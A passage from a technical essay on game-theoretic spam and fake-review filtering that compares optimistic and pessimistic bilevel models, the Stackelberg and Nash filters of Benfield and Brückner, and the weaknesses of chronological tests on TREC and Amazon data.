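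An optimistic solution assumes that the adversary picks the best response that suits the learner most. A pessimistic solution assumes that it picks the one worst for the learner. With $B(w)$ again standing for the set of best responses to $w$, the two problems are

$$\min_w \min_{D\in B(w)} L(w,D) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w \max_{D\in B(w)} L(w,D).$$

In the table, an optimistic learner installs the strict filter and expects to lose 5. A pessimistic learner assumes it would lose 7 with the strict filter and 6 with the lenient one, so it installs the lenient filter. If the adversary breaks the tie against the optimistic learner, that learner loses 7, more than the 6 it would lose if both players moved simultaneously.

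Pessimism in this sense applies only to ties between the adversary's best responses. In the original game, where rewriting cost 3, a pessimistic learner, unlike the worst-case learner, would install the strict filter because it still assumes the spammer will avoid unprofitable work.

Dempe, Mordukhovich and Zemkoho (2017) point out in *Two-level value function approach to nonsmooth optimistic and pessimistic bilevel programs* that a leader may be unable to cooperate with the follower, and then needs the pessimistic version to limit the damage. This describes spam filtering well, but the pessimistic version is harder to solve. An optimistic learner can search over $w$ and $D$ together, as if it controlled both. The pessimistic problem has three levels, as *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) explains: the adversary minimizes its cost, the best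 response that is worst for the learner is selected, and the learner minimizes its own cost under that response.

A pessimistic problem may also have no solution. Suppose the learner's loss is 2 minus the spam score, and the earlier spammer keeps the word "free" while its weight $w$ is below 1.5 and removes it above that. The loss is $2-w$ below 1.5 and 2 above it. At exactly 1.5, it is either 0.5 or 2, depending on whether the spammer keeps the word. The optimistic learner chooses 1.5 and expects a loss of 0.5. The pessimistic learner assumes a loss of 2 at 1.5, so it does better with a weight just below that, such as 1.499, which gives a loss of 0.501. But a weight slightly closer to 1.5 always gives a lower loss, so there is no best weight.

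*A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee that a pessimistic solution exists. They require smooth functions, a bounded set of choices, and a set of best responses that is lower semicontinuous. Lower semicontinuity means that, for every best response to $w$, all models sufficiently near $w$ have a best response close to that one. Removing the word is a best response at 1.5 but not at 1.49, so the example fails this condition. In practice a learner would settle for 1.49 or, if it isn't sure of the spammer's costs, something lower.

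Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game has the pessimistic form, but they assume a strictly convex cost and unrestricted feature vectors, so ties never affect the learner. A spammer who can only add or remove whole words may still face ties like the one at 1.5.

### An adversary that sets word frequencies

Benfield and colleagues gave up both assumptions in 2024. The learner in their model trains on the old messages as they are, together with $m$ new messages that the adversary generates. The adversary doesn't write these one at a time. It chooses two numbers for each word, a steepness $a$ and a cutoff $b$, and the same numbers apply to all of the new messages. Before the game starts, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for every word in every new message. The value of the word in that message is then

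$$t = \frac{1+\tanh\big(a(u-b)\big)}{2}.$$

With a steepness of 100 and $u = 0.7$, a cutoff of 0.4 gives a value of almost exactly 1, which means the message contains the word, while a cutoff of 0.9 gives almost exactly 0. Across many messages, the cutoff is roughly the share of them without the word. The formula lets the adversary vary word frequencies smoothly while the messages stay close to lists of zeros and ones.

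The adversary's cost is the logistic loss with the labels swapped, so the adversary wants spam to look legitimate. There is no transformation cost, so nothing in the formula keeps the new spam close to any real message or makes it advertise anything.

Benfield and colleagues prove that best responses in this model are not unique, using a case with a single new message. Replacing $a$ with $-a$ and $b$ with $2u-b$ leaves the word's value unchanged. For $u = 0.7$, the settings $(5,\,1)$ and $(-5,\,0.4)$ both give 0.047. The same pair shows that the adversary's cost is not convex, because a convex cost can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The midpoint, $(0,\,0.7)$, gives 0.5, which is worse for the spammer than either end if the word raises the spam score.

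These ties make no difference to the learner, however, because both settings produce the same message. Optimism and pessimism differ only when tied responses lead to different losses, and the proof does not show that this can happen. The proof also assumes that a best response exists. An adversary that generates only spam has no best response unless every weight in the filter is zero, because it can always improve its objective slightly by pushing a word's value closer to 0 or 1, and the formula never reaches either.

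### From the game to a system of equations

When the adversary's cost is not convex, the zero-slope condition that solved the 2011 game also lets in maxima and saddle points. Benfield and colleagues therefore use the value function, which is the adversary's lowest achievable cost against each model. Writing $\theta$ for all of the adversary's parameters,

$$V(w) = \min_\theta A(w,\theta), \qquad B(w) = \{\theta : A(w,\theta) - V(w) \le 0\}.$$

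This only restates what a best response is, so it needs no convexity. From it they derive conditions that a locally optimal $w$ must satisfy together with one of the adversary's worst best responses, given two regularity assumptions discussed below. They add the zero-slope condition as a further equation and obtain the system

$$\nabla_w L = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta L - \zeta^2\,\nabla_\theta A = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta A = 0 .$$

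The unknowns are $w$, $\theta$ and the number $\zeta$, which appears squared so that the multiplier can't be negative. With $q$ words there are $5q$ equations and $3q+1$ unknowns, so an exact solution may not exist.

The Levenberg-Marquardt method looks for the point where the sum of the squared errors in the equations is smallest. If $\Phi$ is the list of errors and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives, each step $d$ solves

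$$(J^\top J + \eta I)\,d = -J^\top \Phi .$$

When $\eta$ is large, the method takes a short downhill step. When $\eta$ is close to zero, the method becomes the Gauss-Newton method, which treats the equations as linear and is fast near a solution. Benfield and colleagues divide $\eta$ by 10 whenever progress slows.

The value function does not appear in the system. The solver checks only slopes, so it cannot distinguish a best response from any other flat point of the adversary's cost, which has many nearly flat points. In the tests by Benfield and colleagues, every steepness starts at 1,000. At that steepness, a cutoff of 0.6 keeps a word with $u = 0.7$ and a cutoff of 0.8 removes it, and the slope is below $10^{-80}$ in both cases. Both cutoffs therefore satisfy the adversary's equation to within numerical precision, though only one is good for the spammer. This probably helps explain why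 the results depended so heavily on the starting cutoffs, which were set from samples of existing mail.

### Keeping the message meaningful

An adversary without limits can turn spam into something no spammer would send. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) address this in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*. Their adversary starts with real messages, each represented by a vector, and may change a vector $x^0$ into $x$ only if

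$$\frac{x\cdot x^0}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x^0\rVert} \ge \delta .$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors come from BERT, a Google language model that maps texts with similar meanings to vectors with similar directions.

One example starts with a spam email that says an account has been compromised and asks the reader to click to recover it. The table compares a reworded version, which says the account is in danger, with a string of random letters.

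| New message | Cosine similarity to the original | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded warning | 0.992 | 0.869 |
| Random letters | 0.735 | 0.443 |

An adversary without limits prefers the random letters because they have the lower loss. A threshold of 0.9 rules them out and still allows the rewording. According to the paper, the reworded email evades the filter. But under the paper's definition of loss, the reworded email's loss of 0.869 corresponds to a spam probability of about 58 percent, so a filter that blocks everything above 50 percent would catch it.

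The learner has to choose the threshold $\delta$, which should be low for an aggressive adversary and high for one that makes small edits. Providers rarely have the earlier drafts of a spam email, so the learner usually can't measure how similar the original and altered messages are. Benfield and colleagues suggest trying several thresholds and comparing the results.

Cosine similarity limits the direction of a vector but not its length. In the two-word filter with weights 2 and −1, the spam vector $(1, 0)$ has a score of 2. Shrinking it to $(0.01, 0)$ lowers the score to 0.02 and keeps the cosine similarity to the original at 1. The spammer can keep shrinking the vector and never reach a best response, because the zero vector has no direction and the model excludes it. If the threshold allows a direction with a negative score, as any $\delta$ below about 0.447 does here, the spammer can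 instead lengthen the vector and lower the score without limit. A best response exists only at the boundary between these two cases, where the lowest permitted score is exactly zero. Restricting the length to a fixed range would solve the problem.

The proof that ties occur shifts weight between features without changing the score. In the two-word filter, $(0.8,\,0.1)$ and $(0.75,\,0)$ both score 1.5, so the spammer is indifferent between them if the threshold permits both. The proof starts from a message that minimizes the adversary's loss when the choice of message is unrestricted, so it does not cover the logistic loss, for which no such message exists. The ties it constructs are again harmless, because the learner's loss depends only on the score. Every tie in the text model is harmless too, because the adversary chooses each message separately and its loss always rises or always falls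 with the score. Tied versions of a message must therefore have the same score, and the optimistic and pessimistic solutions coincide.

For positive thresholds, including all of those Benfield and colleagues test, the permitted region is a convex cone around the original vector. The adversary's loss is also convex in $x$, so the text model doesn't need a method for nonconvex adversaries. Benfield and colleagues try to prove that the region is nonconvex for every threshold between −1 and 1, but their argument requires a negative threshold. They take a vector $x$ on the edge of the region that points away from the original, and reorder its entries to get a second vector. A point between the two is shorter, which makes its negative similarity more negative and puts it outside the region.

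The solution method is similar to the one from 2024, with extra multipliers for the similarity limits. At a solution, each multiplier must be zero unless the message is at its limit. The solver expresses these conditions as equations with the Fischer-Burmeister function $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}-a-b$, which is zero exactly when neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative and at least one is zero. Changing a vector's length doesn't affect its similarity, so the limits can't counteract the adversary's incentive to shrink or stretch a message. An exact solution must therefore give every altered message a score of zero.

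### The equations in the one-feature example

Both systems contain the equation $\nabla_w L = 0$, with the data held fixed. This is the learner's condition for a Nash equilibrium, and it omits the interaction term. Benfield and colleagues note that their 2024 conditions are necessary for a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, of the min-max problem.

The one-feature example without a penalty is a simple test. The costs are

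$$L = (w\hat x-1)^2, \qquad A = (w\hat x)^2 + (\hat x-1)^2,$$

and the Stackelberg solution is $w = 1$ with $\hat x = 1/2$. At this point $\nabla_w L$ is $-1/2$. The slope of $L$ with respect to the feature is $-1$ and the adversary's slope is 0, so the equation with $\zeta$ becomes $-1 = 0$. The true solution violates both equations.

No other point satisfies the system either, because any point where both $\nabla_w L = 0$ and $\nabla_\theta A = 0$ would be a Nash equilibrium, and this example has none.

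A numerical solver may still report success, because the errors shrink toward zero as $w$ and $\zeta$ grow together. With $w = 150$, $\zeta = 10{,}000$ and a suitable $\hat x$ close to the adversary's best response, the sum of squared errors is about $7.8\times10^{-9}$, below the tolerance of $10^{-8}$ that Benfield and colleagues use. The learner's loss there is 0.987, compared with 0.25 at $w = 1$.

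With the penalty of $0.1w^2$, the equations $\nabla_w L = 0$ and $\nabla_\theta A = 0$ give the Nash equilibrium at $w \approx 1.574$, not the Stackelberg solution at $w \approx 0.780$. The Nash equilibrium does not satisfy the remaining equation, so the full system again has no solution.

### The assumption that excludes this case

The 2024 theorem is not contradicted by the example, because it assumes that the adversary has a uniform weak sharp minimum. For some fixed number $\rho$, every model $w'$ and response $\theta'$ near the solution must satisfy

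$$\text{distance from } \theta' \text{ to } B(w') \;\le\; \rho\,\big(A(w',\theta') - V(w')\big).$$

This condition requires the adversary's cost to rise at least in proportion to the distance from its best response, like the sides of a V. Mehlitz, Minchenko and Zemkoho (2020) define the condition in *A note on partial calmness for bilevel optimization problems* and show that it implies partial calmness, a property they call "celebrated but restrictive". *R-regularity of set-valued mappings* (2020) describes the condition as generally hard to verify from its definition.

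In the one-feature example with $w = 1$, a response at distance $d$ from the best one raises the adversary's cost by $2d^2$. For $d = 0.01$ the increase is 0.0002, so $\rho$ must be at least 50. For $d = 0.001$, $\rho$ must be at least 500, and no fixed value is large enough for all distances.

The same thing happens with any smooth cost if the adversary's choice is unrestricted. Near its minimum, such a cost rises no faster than the square of the distance from the minimum, so the condition can hold only if all the responses near the best one are equally good. The condition therefore fails for the 2011 adversary and for the one in the least-squares games, because their costs are strictly convex.

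A V-shaped cost does satisfy the condition. Suppose the adversary pays 2 per unit of change to a feature and gains $w$ for each unit it lowers the feature. As long as $w$ is below 2, the adversary leaves the feature alone. A small enough change in $w$ doesn't alter this response, so the interaction term is zero and the learner has no local change in the adversary's behavior to anticipate.

The 2024 theorem also assumes that the adversary's best response that is worst for the learner can be chosen to vary continuously with the model. This excludes some cases in which pessimism matters most. Suppose the adversary is always indifferent between two responses, and the learner's loss is $(w-1)^2$ under one and $(w+1)^2$ under the other. The pessimistic choice is $w = 0$, where the slopes are $-2$ and $2$, which average to zero although neither slope is zero. The general conditions of Dempe and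 colleagues cover this case by taking a weighted average over several worst responses. When the continuity assumption holds, one response is enough.

For the 2025 model, Benfield and colleagues replace the weak sharp minimum with a form of calmness. If the cost of a response is within $\varepsilon$ of the adversary's lowest, there must be a model and an exact best response to it that together lie within a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the original model and response. The one-feature example also fails this condition, because letting the model move shortens the distance by only about a tenth, and the distance still shrinks like the square root of $\varepsilon$.

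Ye (2019) discusses the underlying difficulty in *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization*. When neither player has constraints, stationarity conditions based on the value function can hold only if the leader's cost is flat in the follower's action, which Ye calls a very strong requirement. For convex followers, Ye gives another condition that uses second derivatives. In the one-feature example it asks for a number $v$ with

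$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + v\,\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial \hat x\,\partial w} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat x} + v\,\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial \hat x^2} = 0 .$$

At $w = 1$, the right equation is $-1+4v = 0$, so $v = 1/4$. The left equation is then $-\tfrac12 + 2\cdot\tfrac14 = 0$, which holds. The Stackelberg solution satisfies both equations because the second derivatives account for how the adversary's response shifts when the model changes.

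A filter that solves the equations of Benfield and colleagues can be called a Stackelberg solution only after someone has checked the regularity assumptions and compared the filter with other candidates. With the logistic loss, $\nabla_w L = 0$ does guarantee that the filter is the best fit to the old mail and the generated spam combined. Whether this helps on future mail depends on how closely the generated spam resembles what spammers later send.

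## What tests on dated email and reviews found

Researchers usually measure how well a filter works on future mail by training it on the oldest messages in a dated collection and testing it on the rest. Brückner and Scheffer did this in 2011 with four collections.

| Collection | Messages | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from an email provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
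| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

A spam trap is an address that exists only to attract spam. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of evaluations run by NIST. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, by Cormack and Lynam, describes the conference's 2007 collection as all the mail that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July.

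Brückner and Scheffer randomly drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, trained every method on these 400, and repeated this 20 times. They then split the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks and computed each filter's F-measure on each block. The F-measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of spam blocked and the share of blocked mail that is spam.

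Four collections with 20 blocks each give 80 comparisons between any two methods. A method won a comparison if its average F-measure over the 20 training draws was higher and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level in a paired t-test. The table gives wins and losses for the game-based filters in the left column. The third opponent is the worst-case SVM of Teo and colleagues.

| | Plain SVM | Plain logistic regression | Worst-case SVM | Nash logistic regression |
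|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic adversary | 69–6 | 57–5 | 30–18 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear adversary | 54–6 | 48–6 | 23–20 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case adversary | 50–8 | 29–0 | 10–39 | 2–57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 40–6 | |

All four clearly beat the two plain methods. The Stackelberg filter with the logistic adversary is the only method with more wins than losses against every other, and Brückner and Scheffer rank it first. But it performed about as well as Nash logistic regression, since 50 of their 80 comparisons showed no significant difference. Nash logistic regression, the simultaneous game, has the better total record over all six opponents, with 288 wins and 41 losses compared with 243 and 62 for the logistic Stackelberg filter.

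 The order of moves therefore made less difference than whether the learner modelled the sender at all.

The t-tests account only for chance differences in which 400 old messages a filter trained on. They give little evidence of how the filters would perform on another provider's mail. Blocks from the same collection also resemble each other, so a filter that suits one collection can win on many of its blocks. The linear adversary gave slightly better results than the logistic one on the provider's mail and slightly worse results on the mailing lists.

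On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer think that mail hardly changed over the three months the data covers, so there was little change for the game-based filters to account for.

### The same collections in 2012

Brückner and colleagues tested the simultaneous game on the same four collections. Nash logistic regression beat plain logistic regression 59–5 and the plain SVM 57–8. The Nash SVM did a little better, beating them 71–2 and 65–2, and it beat Nash logistic regression 30–22. The feature-deletion method of Globerson and Roweis only just beat the plain SVM, 16–13, and lost clearly to both Nash models. The comparison did not include a Stackelberg filter.

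Of the two plain methods, logistic regression won 44–6 in the 2011 paper, and the SVM won 40–2 in the 2012 paper. Differences in tuning are a likely reason for the reversal. If tuning can reverse such a lopsided result, a 16–14 score between two game-based filters is very weak evidence that one is better.

The weight of the transformation cost, $\gamma$, is especially hard to tune. Brückner and colleagues trained on samples from the 2,000 oldest messages and tried to choose $\gamma$ using the next 2,000. Changing $\gamma$ had almost no effect on the F-measure for those messages, although the settings mattered much more on later mail. They concluded that $\gamma$ is hard to estimate without labeled mail from the period when the filter will be used, and fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine. The 2011 study had chosen its settings by cross-validation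 within the 400 training messages, which presumably contained even less information about future senders.

Both papers also varied the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200 on the provider's mail. The game-based filters had their largest advantage with small training sets, and the gap narrowed as the sets grew. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from protection against overfitting, because extra mail from the same old period contains no reaction to a new filter. The results on TREC 2007 point the other way. The training sets there were just as small, but the game-based filters gained little. (The plain filters already did very well on that collection, so there was not much room for improvement.)

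### A simulated sender

In another test, Brückner and colleagues simulated the sender. The learner trained on one sample of 400 old messages, and the sender rewrote a different sample according to the Nash equilibrium. The table gives average F-measures over 100 repetitions for plain and Nash logistic regression.

| Collection | Unchanged mail, plain | Unchanged mail, Nash | Rewritten mail, plain | Rewritten mail, Nash |
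|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter does better on rewritten mail and worse on unchanged mail. On the provider's mail, it scores 0.033 lower without an attack and 0.013 higher under one. If attacks are intermittent, its average score there is higher only when they happen more than about 72 percent of the time. On the mailing lists, the threshold is 14 percent.

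This sender behaves exactly as the Nash filter's design assumes, which favors that filter. On the other hand, the sender gives the plain filter the mail it would have prepared against a Nash filter, and a sender who adapted to the plain filter would probably do more damage.

### Year-by-year tests

Benfield and colleagues tested their 2024 model on two collections that span more years. One, which they call TREC, has 68,338 emails dated 1993 to 2007. The other has 3,185,845 Amazon reviews of cell phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014, labeled as fake or legitimate. For each, they trained on the earliest 2,000 items, represented by the 1,000 most common words, and split the rest into test sets by year.

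They replaced the F-measure because it can reward a useless filter. If 90 of 100 messages are spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.95. Their alternative is

$$P_4 = \frac{4\cdot TP\cdot TN}{4\cdot TP\cdot TN+(TP+TN)(FP+FN)},$$

where $TP$ is the number of spam messages blocked, $TN$ the number of legitimate messages delivered, $FP$ the number of legitimate messages blocked and $FN$ the number of spam messages delivered. The filter that blocks everything has $TN = 0$ and therefore a $P_4$ of 0.

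$P_4$ is also less sensitive than the F-measure to the share of spam, though it still varies with it. In the yearly TREC test sets of the 2025 study, between 20.7 and 39.4 percent of messages were spam. A filter that always caught 90 percent of spam and blocked 5 percent of legitimate mail would have an F-measure of 0.86 at the lower share and 0.91 at the higher one, while its $P_4$ would rise from 0.91 to 0.93. $P_4$ can therefore change slightly from year to year even if neither spam nor legitimate mail becomes harder to classify.

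On the emails, the game-trained classifier generally did worse than plain logistic regression up to 2001 and noticeably better in later years. On the reviews, it did worse or no better in 2004 and 2005 and consistently better after that. Benfield and colleagues expected the poor start because the generated data probably don't resemble emails or reviews from the years just after the training period.

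Whether the classifier from Benfield and colleagues beats the 2011 Stackelberg filter depends on how much data the adversary generates. They tried seven amounts, from 5 to 25 percent of the spam or fake reviews in the training set. On the emails, their classifier beat the 2011 filter with at least one of these amounts in every year from 2003. On the reviews, it did worse than the filter with all seven amounts from 2004 to 2006, matched or beat it with at least one in each year from 2007, and beat it with all seven from 2012 to 2014. The smallest amounts, 5 and 7.5 percent, worked best, and large amounts usually made the classifier worse.

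The results also depended heavily on where the solver started. Setting the adversary's initial word frequencies to those of a random sample of real messages worked most reliably, but different samples still led to different yearly scores. Another starting value in the solver also affected performance, with no clear pattern. Someone training a filter for future mail would have to choose these starting points without knowing how the filter would score on that mail.

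### Choosing the best setting for each year

The 2025 model by Benfield and colleagues limits how far the adversary can change a message's direction in the BERT vector space. It appears to do better still, beating the plain classifier in every test year on both emails and reviews. It also beats the 2011 filter in most years, though not on the 2006 emails.

But the plot behind this result shows the best classifier for each year. Benfield and colleagues tried four sizes for the adversary's sample and three similarity thresholds, which makes 12 combinations. Choosing the best combination after seeing each year's scores inflates the result, and a provider could not choose filters for future years this way. If all 12 combinations were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would still score about 0.016 above their average. The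 real combinations are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

Their tests with 100 random starting points give a better idea of typical performance. When the adversary could change two messages and the threshold was 0.999, the distance between the model's yearly email scores and the plain classifier's was 0.0147. This is a Euclidean distance, so if it covers all eight yearly test sets, the scores typically differ by only about 0.005 in a given year. The distance doesn't show which classifier was better. Letting the adversary change ten messages worked better than letting it change fewer in 2001 and 2006, but worse in 2002 and 2003.

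Limiting the adversary made training more dependable. Scores across the 100 starting points varied much less than the 2024 model's, so a user would need fewer attempts to find a good classifier. The loosest threshold, 0.9, consistently had the lowest median score, which supports the argument that an adversary with too much freedom produces unrealistic spam.

The plain classifier's scores on the reviews did not decline over time in this study, although they had declined gradually in the 2024 study. The main change between the two studies was from word lists to BERT vectors. Google published BERT in 2018, after the last review in the test, so the vectors may already have reflected later language. Benfield and colleagues suggest instead that writers of fake reviews changed their strategies less than spammers did.

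### Spam with altered dates

The TREC results have a more basic problem. According to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, the organizers built that year's English collection from about 14,000 messages gathered from the web, nearly all of them legitimate, and spam collected in May 2006. They paired each spam message with a legitimate one and altered the spam's header so that it seemed to have reached the same server at about the same time. They also changed names and addresses in the text to match.

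The overview gives the number of added messages as about 38,000, but *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) gives about 22,000. The lower figure fits the collection's total of 24,912 spam messages much better. If it is right, about nine in ten of the collection's spam messages come from May 2006, regardless of the dates in their headers.

This was a reasonable way to build a test for spam filters, but the resulting collection can't show how spam changed over time, because a spam message dated 1999 and another dated 2005 were most likely collected in the same month. Benfield and colleagues attribute the plain classifier's decline on TREC to spammers changing their approach, and their own model's later gains to its anticipating those changes. If their yearly test sets come from this collection, both results must mostly have other causes, perhaps changes in the legitimate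 mail, which does have real dates, or in the share of spam.

It is unclear exactly which messages the two papers used. The 2024 paper says its 68,338 emails come from the 2006 and 2007 collections, while the 2025 paper gives the same total for 2006 alone. The English collection for 2006 has 37,822 messages and the 2007 collection has 75,419. About two thirds of each is spam, a far larger share than in the yearly test sets. The 2007 collection covers only three months, so it can't supply a real timeline back to 1993. The organizers altered the dates of spam in the Chinese collection for 2006 as well.

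The Amazon reviews may have a different weakness, which is that a formula may have produced their labels. Benfield and colleagues took the reviews from work by Naveed Hussain and others on detecting fake reviews. *Spam Review Detection through Behavioral and Linguistic Approaches*, a thesis on Amazon reviews, describes a method that identifies fake reviews using a spam score computed from 13 features of reviewers' behavior. If the labels came from a score like this, the tests measure agreement with the score, and some reviews labeled fake may be honest.

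### What a chronological test can measure

The collections of Brückner and Scheffer do not depend on altered dates in this way, and their results are good evidence that game-based filters trained on a few hundred messages withstand changes in mail better than plain filters do. But the later mail in any such collection was written before the tested filter existed, so its senders were responding to other filters or to changes in what they had to sell. The test therefore measures how well a filter copes with changes that do not depend on which filter is tested.

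A chronological test therefore cannot detect the benefit of committing first. In the filter game with ten spam messages, any test on a fixed set of mail would favor the lenient filter, even though the strict filter is the better commitment because it discourages rewriting. The Stackelberg and Nash filters nearly tied in 2011, but that result does not show which would do better against spammers who could react.

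Testing on several collections instead of several years doesn't solve this, because differences between collections are not responses to a filter either. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends the pessimistic spam game and uses four collections, including Ling-Spam and 33,715 messages from the Enron corpus. It is partly concerned with filters that work on one collection and fail on another, a problem worth testing for.

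The filters in the chronological tests also stay fixed, in some cases for years, while a real provider can retrain. In the TREC 2006 evaluation, filters received each message's correct label either immediately or after a delay of roughly 500 to 1,000 messages. Cormack measured how often a random spam message got a lower spam score than a random legitimate one. For one of the best filters, the delay raised this rate from 0.13 to 0.37 percent on one person's mail and from 0.036 to 0.065 percent on another's. A more demanding test would compare the game-based filters with a plain filter that retrains every month.

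None of these studies deployed its filter and recorded how spammers or fake reviewers responded. An email provider could do this by assigning different filters to random groups of recipients and comparing the spam each group then receives. The groups would have to be separate enough, for example on different mail domains, for senders to notice the difference and adapt to each filter.

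## What the attacker is assumed to know

Nobody has recorded how spammers respond to a game-based filter, so the games have to assume a response. The Stackelberg games described so far assume that the adversary sees the deployed model and finds the response with the lowest cost, and that the learner knows the adversary's costs. In the simultaneous game, the adversary doesn't see the model but has to know the learner's costs.

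| Assumption | Stackelberg game | Simultaneous (Nash) game |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary sees the model before acting | Yes | No |
| The adversary minimizes its cost exactly | Yes | Yes |
| The learner knows the adversary's costs | Yes | Yes |
| The adversary knows the learner's costs | No | Yes |

A worst-case learner needs none of these assumptions, only a limit on how far the data can change.

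Brückner and Scheffer require the adversary to find a global minimum of its cost function, which is a lot to expect of a spammer. In their simplified game, the adversary can do this by solving one equation per message, but a real spammer who tries different wordings may stop at the first one that works.

### Whether the adversary can see the filter

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer argued for assuming full observation because spammers can experiment with the filter and learn from past campaigns. In their paper on the simultaneous game, Brückner and colleagues called the same assumption "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", because neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full documentation of their security measures. The two positions are compatible, since a provider can keep its weights secret and still reveal a good deal through the messages it delivers. Recent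 tests with adaptive attackers suggest that a defense tested only against fixed attacks may be much weaker than it looks.

The word "pessimistic" is a little misleading, however, because the learner's advantage from moving first depends on being observed.

The one-feature game with a penalty of $0.1w^2$ shows what happens when the learner is wrong about what the adversary can see. The learner's best commitment is a weight of 0.78, the Nash weight is 1.57, and an ordinary fit to honest data gives 0.91. The table shows the learner's cost for each weight against three adversaries: one that sees the weight and responds optimally, one that can't see it and plays its Nash action (cutting the feature from 1 to 0.288), and one that leaves the feature alone.

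| Learner's weight | Adversary sees the weight | Adversary plays the Nash action unseen | Adversary does not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, 0.78 | 0.326 | 0.663 | 0.109 |
| Nash, 1.57 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.577 |
| Ordinary, 0.91 | 0.335 | 0.628 | 0.091 |

The learner's loss with the Stackelberg weight of 0.78 is twice as large when the adversary can't see the weight. That adversary expects a weight of 1.57 and reduces the feature accordingly, so the prediction is only 0.22. A learner who has committed to 0.78 is therefore better off if the adversary knows it.

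The learner's cost at the Nash weight is the same whether or not the adversary sees the weight, because the adversary's Nash action is already the best response to it. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a learner may be ill-advised to play the Nash equilibrium if the adversary can probe the model. In this example, probing doesn't raise the learner's cost, but by playing the Nash weight the learner misses the chance to lower it by 0.221. The Nash weight does far worse if the adversary doesn't react at all. It then predicts 1.57 instead of 1, and the learner's cost is more than six times that of the ordinary fit.

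The Nash weight gives the learner the lowest maximum cost across the three columns. The ordinary weight stays closest to the best choice in every column in this example, with a cost never more than 0.081 above the lowest. A learner who is sure that the adversary will react, but not whether it can see the weight, should prefer the Stackelberg weight to the Nash weight if the probability that the adversary sees it exceeds about 34 percent.

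### Uncertainty about the adversary's costs

A learner may also be wrong about $\gamma$, the weight of the transformation cost. Suppose it assumes $\gamma = 1$ and commits to a weight of 0.78, and the adversary sees this and responds optimally. If $\gamma$ is really 4, the learner's cost is 0.165, compared with 0.140 at the best weight of 0.99. If $\gamma$ is really 1/4, the cost is 0.658, compared with 0.585 at the best weight of 0.45. In this example, the learner loses more by overestimating the adversary's costs than by underestimating them.

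*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) gives the learner a prior, a probability distribution over what the adversary might want. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the learner's model minimizes its average loss over this prior, and each possible adversary plays a best response to the model. The players still move simultaneously. If the prior puts all its probability on one possibility, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) points out.

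In these games, the learner does not know how much the adversary cares about the prediction for each data point. In the one-feature game, caring four times as much has the same effect as dividing $\gamma$ by 4. Suppose that $\gamma$ is equally likely to be 4 or 1/4, and only the adversary knows which. The Bayesian equilibrium weight is then 1.15, and the learner's average cost is 0.476. A learner who was certain that $\gamma = 1$ would use the Nash weight of 1.57, and its average cost would be 0.614 if the adversary responded to that weight.

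A learner who moves first can use the same prior. Its best commitment is a weight of 0.74, which gives an average cost of 0.411. The weight of 0.78, chosen assuming $\gamma = 1$, gives 0.412. Here, being able to commit matters much more than allowing for uncertainty about $\gamma$.

Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which a regression game has exactly one Bayesian equilibrium, and compared the resulting strategy experimentally with the Nash strategy, the worst-case strategy and ordinary linear regression. According to Guo and colleagues, the uniqueness result covers only quadratic costs, and the algorithms available at the time had no convergence guarantee. Guo and colleagues extended existence and uniqueness to a class of smooth convex costs that can include the logistic loss. They also gave algorithms guaranteed to converge in special cases, such as a prior with finitely many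 possibilities.

### Several kinds of adversary at once

A mail provider usually faces several kinds of spammer at once. One way to model this is to nest two games. In the inner game, the learner finds a good filter against each kind of spammer separately. In the outer game, it chooses how often to use each filter against the whole mix of spammers.

The filter game from the beginning shows why mixing can help. Suppose rewriting lowers the payoff by 3 for half of the spammers, as before, and by 1 for the other half. The lenient filter gives the learner a loss of 6 against both types. The strict filter gives a loss of 5 against the first type, which sends plain messages, and 7 against the second, which rewrites anyway. The average is again 6, so neither filter is better.

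If the learner uses the strict filter on a random 51 percent of messages, the first type still finds rewriting slightly unprofitable, and the learner's loss against it is 3.53. Randomizing does not deter the second type, and the loss against it is 6.51. The average loss falls to 5.02. To calculate this, the learner must know each type's share as well as its costs.

### Rules that people have to guess

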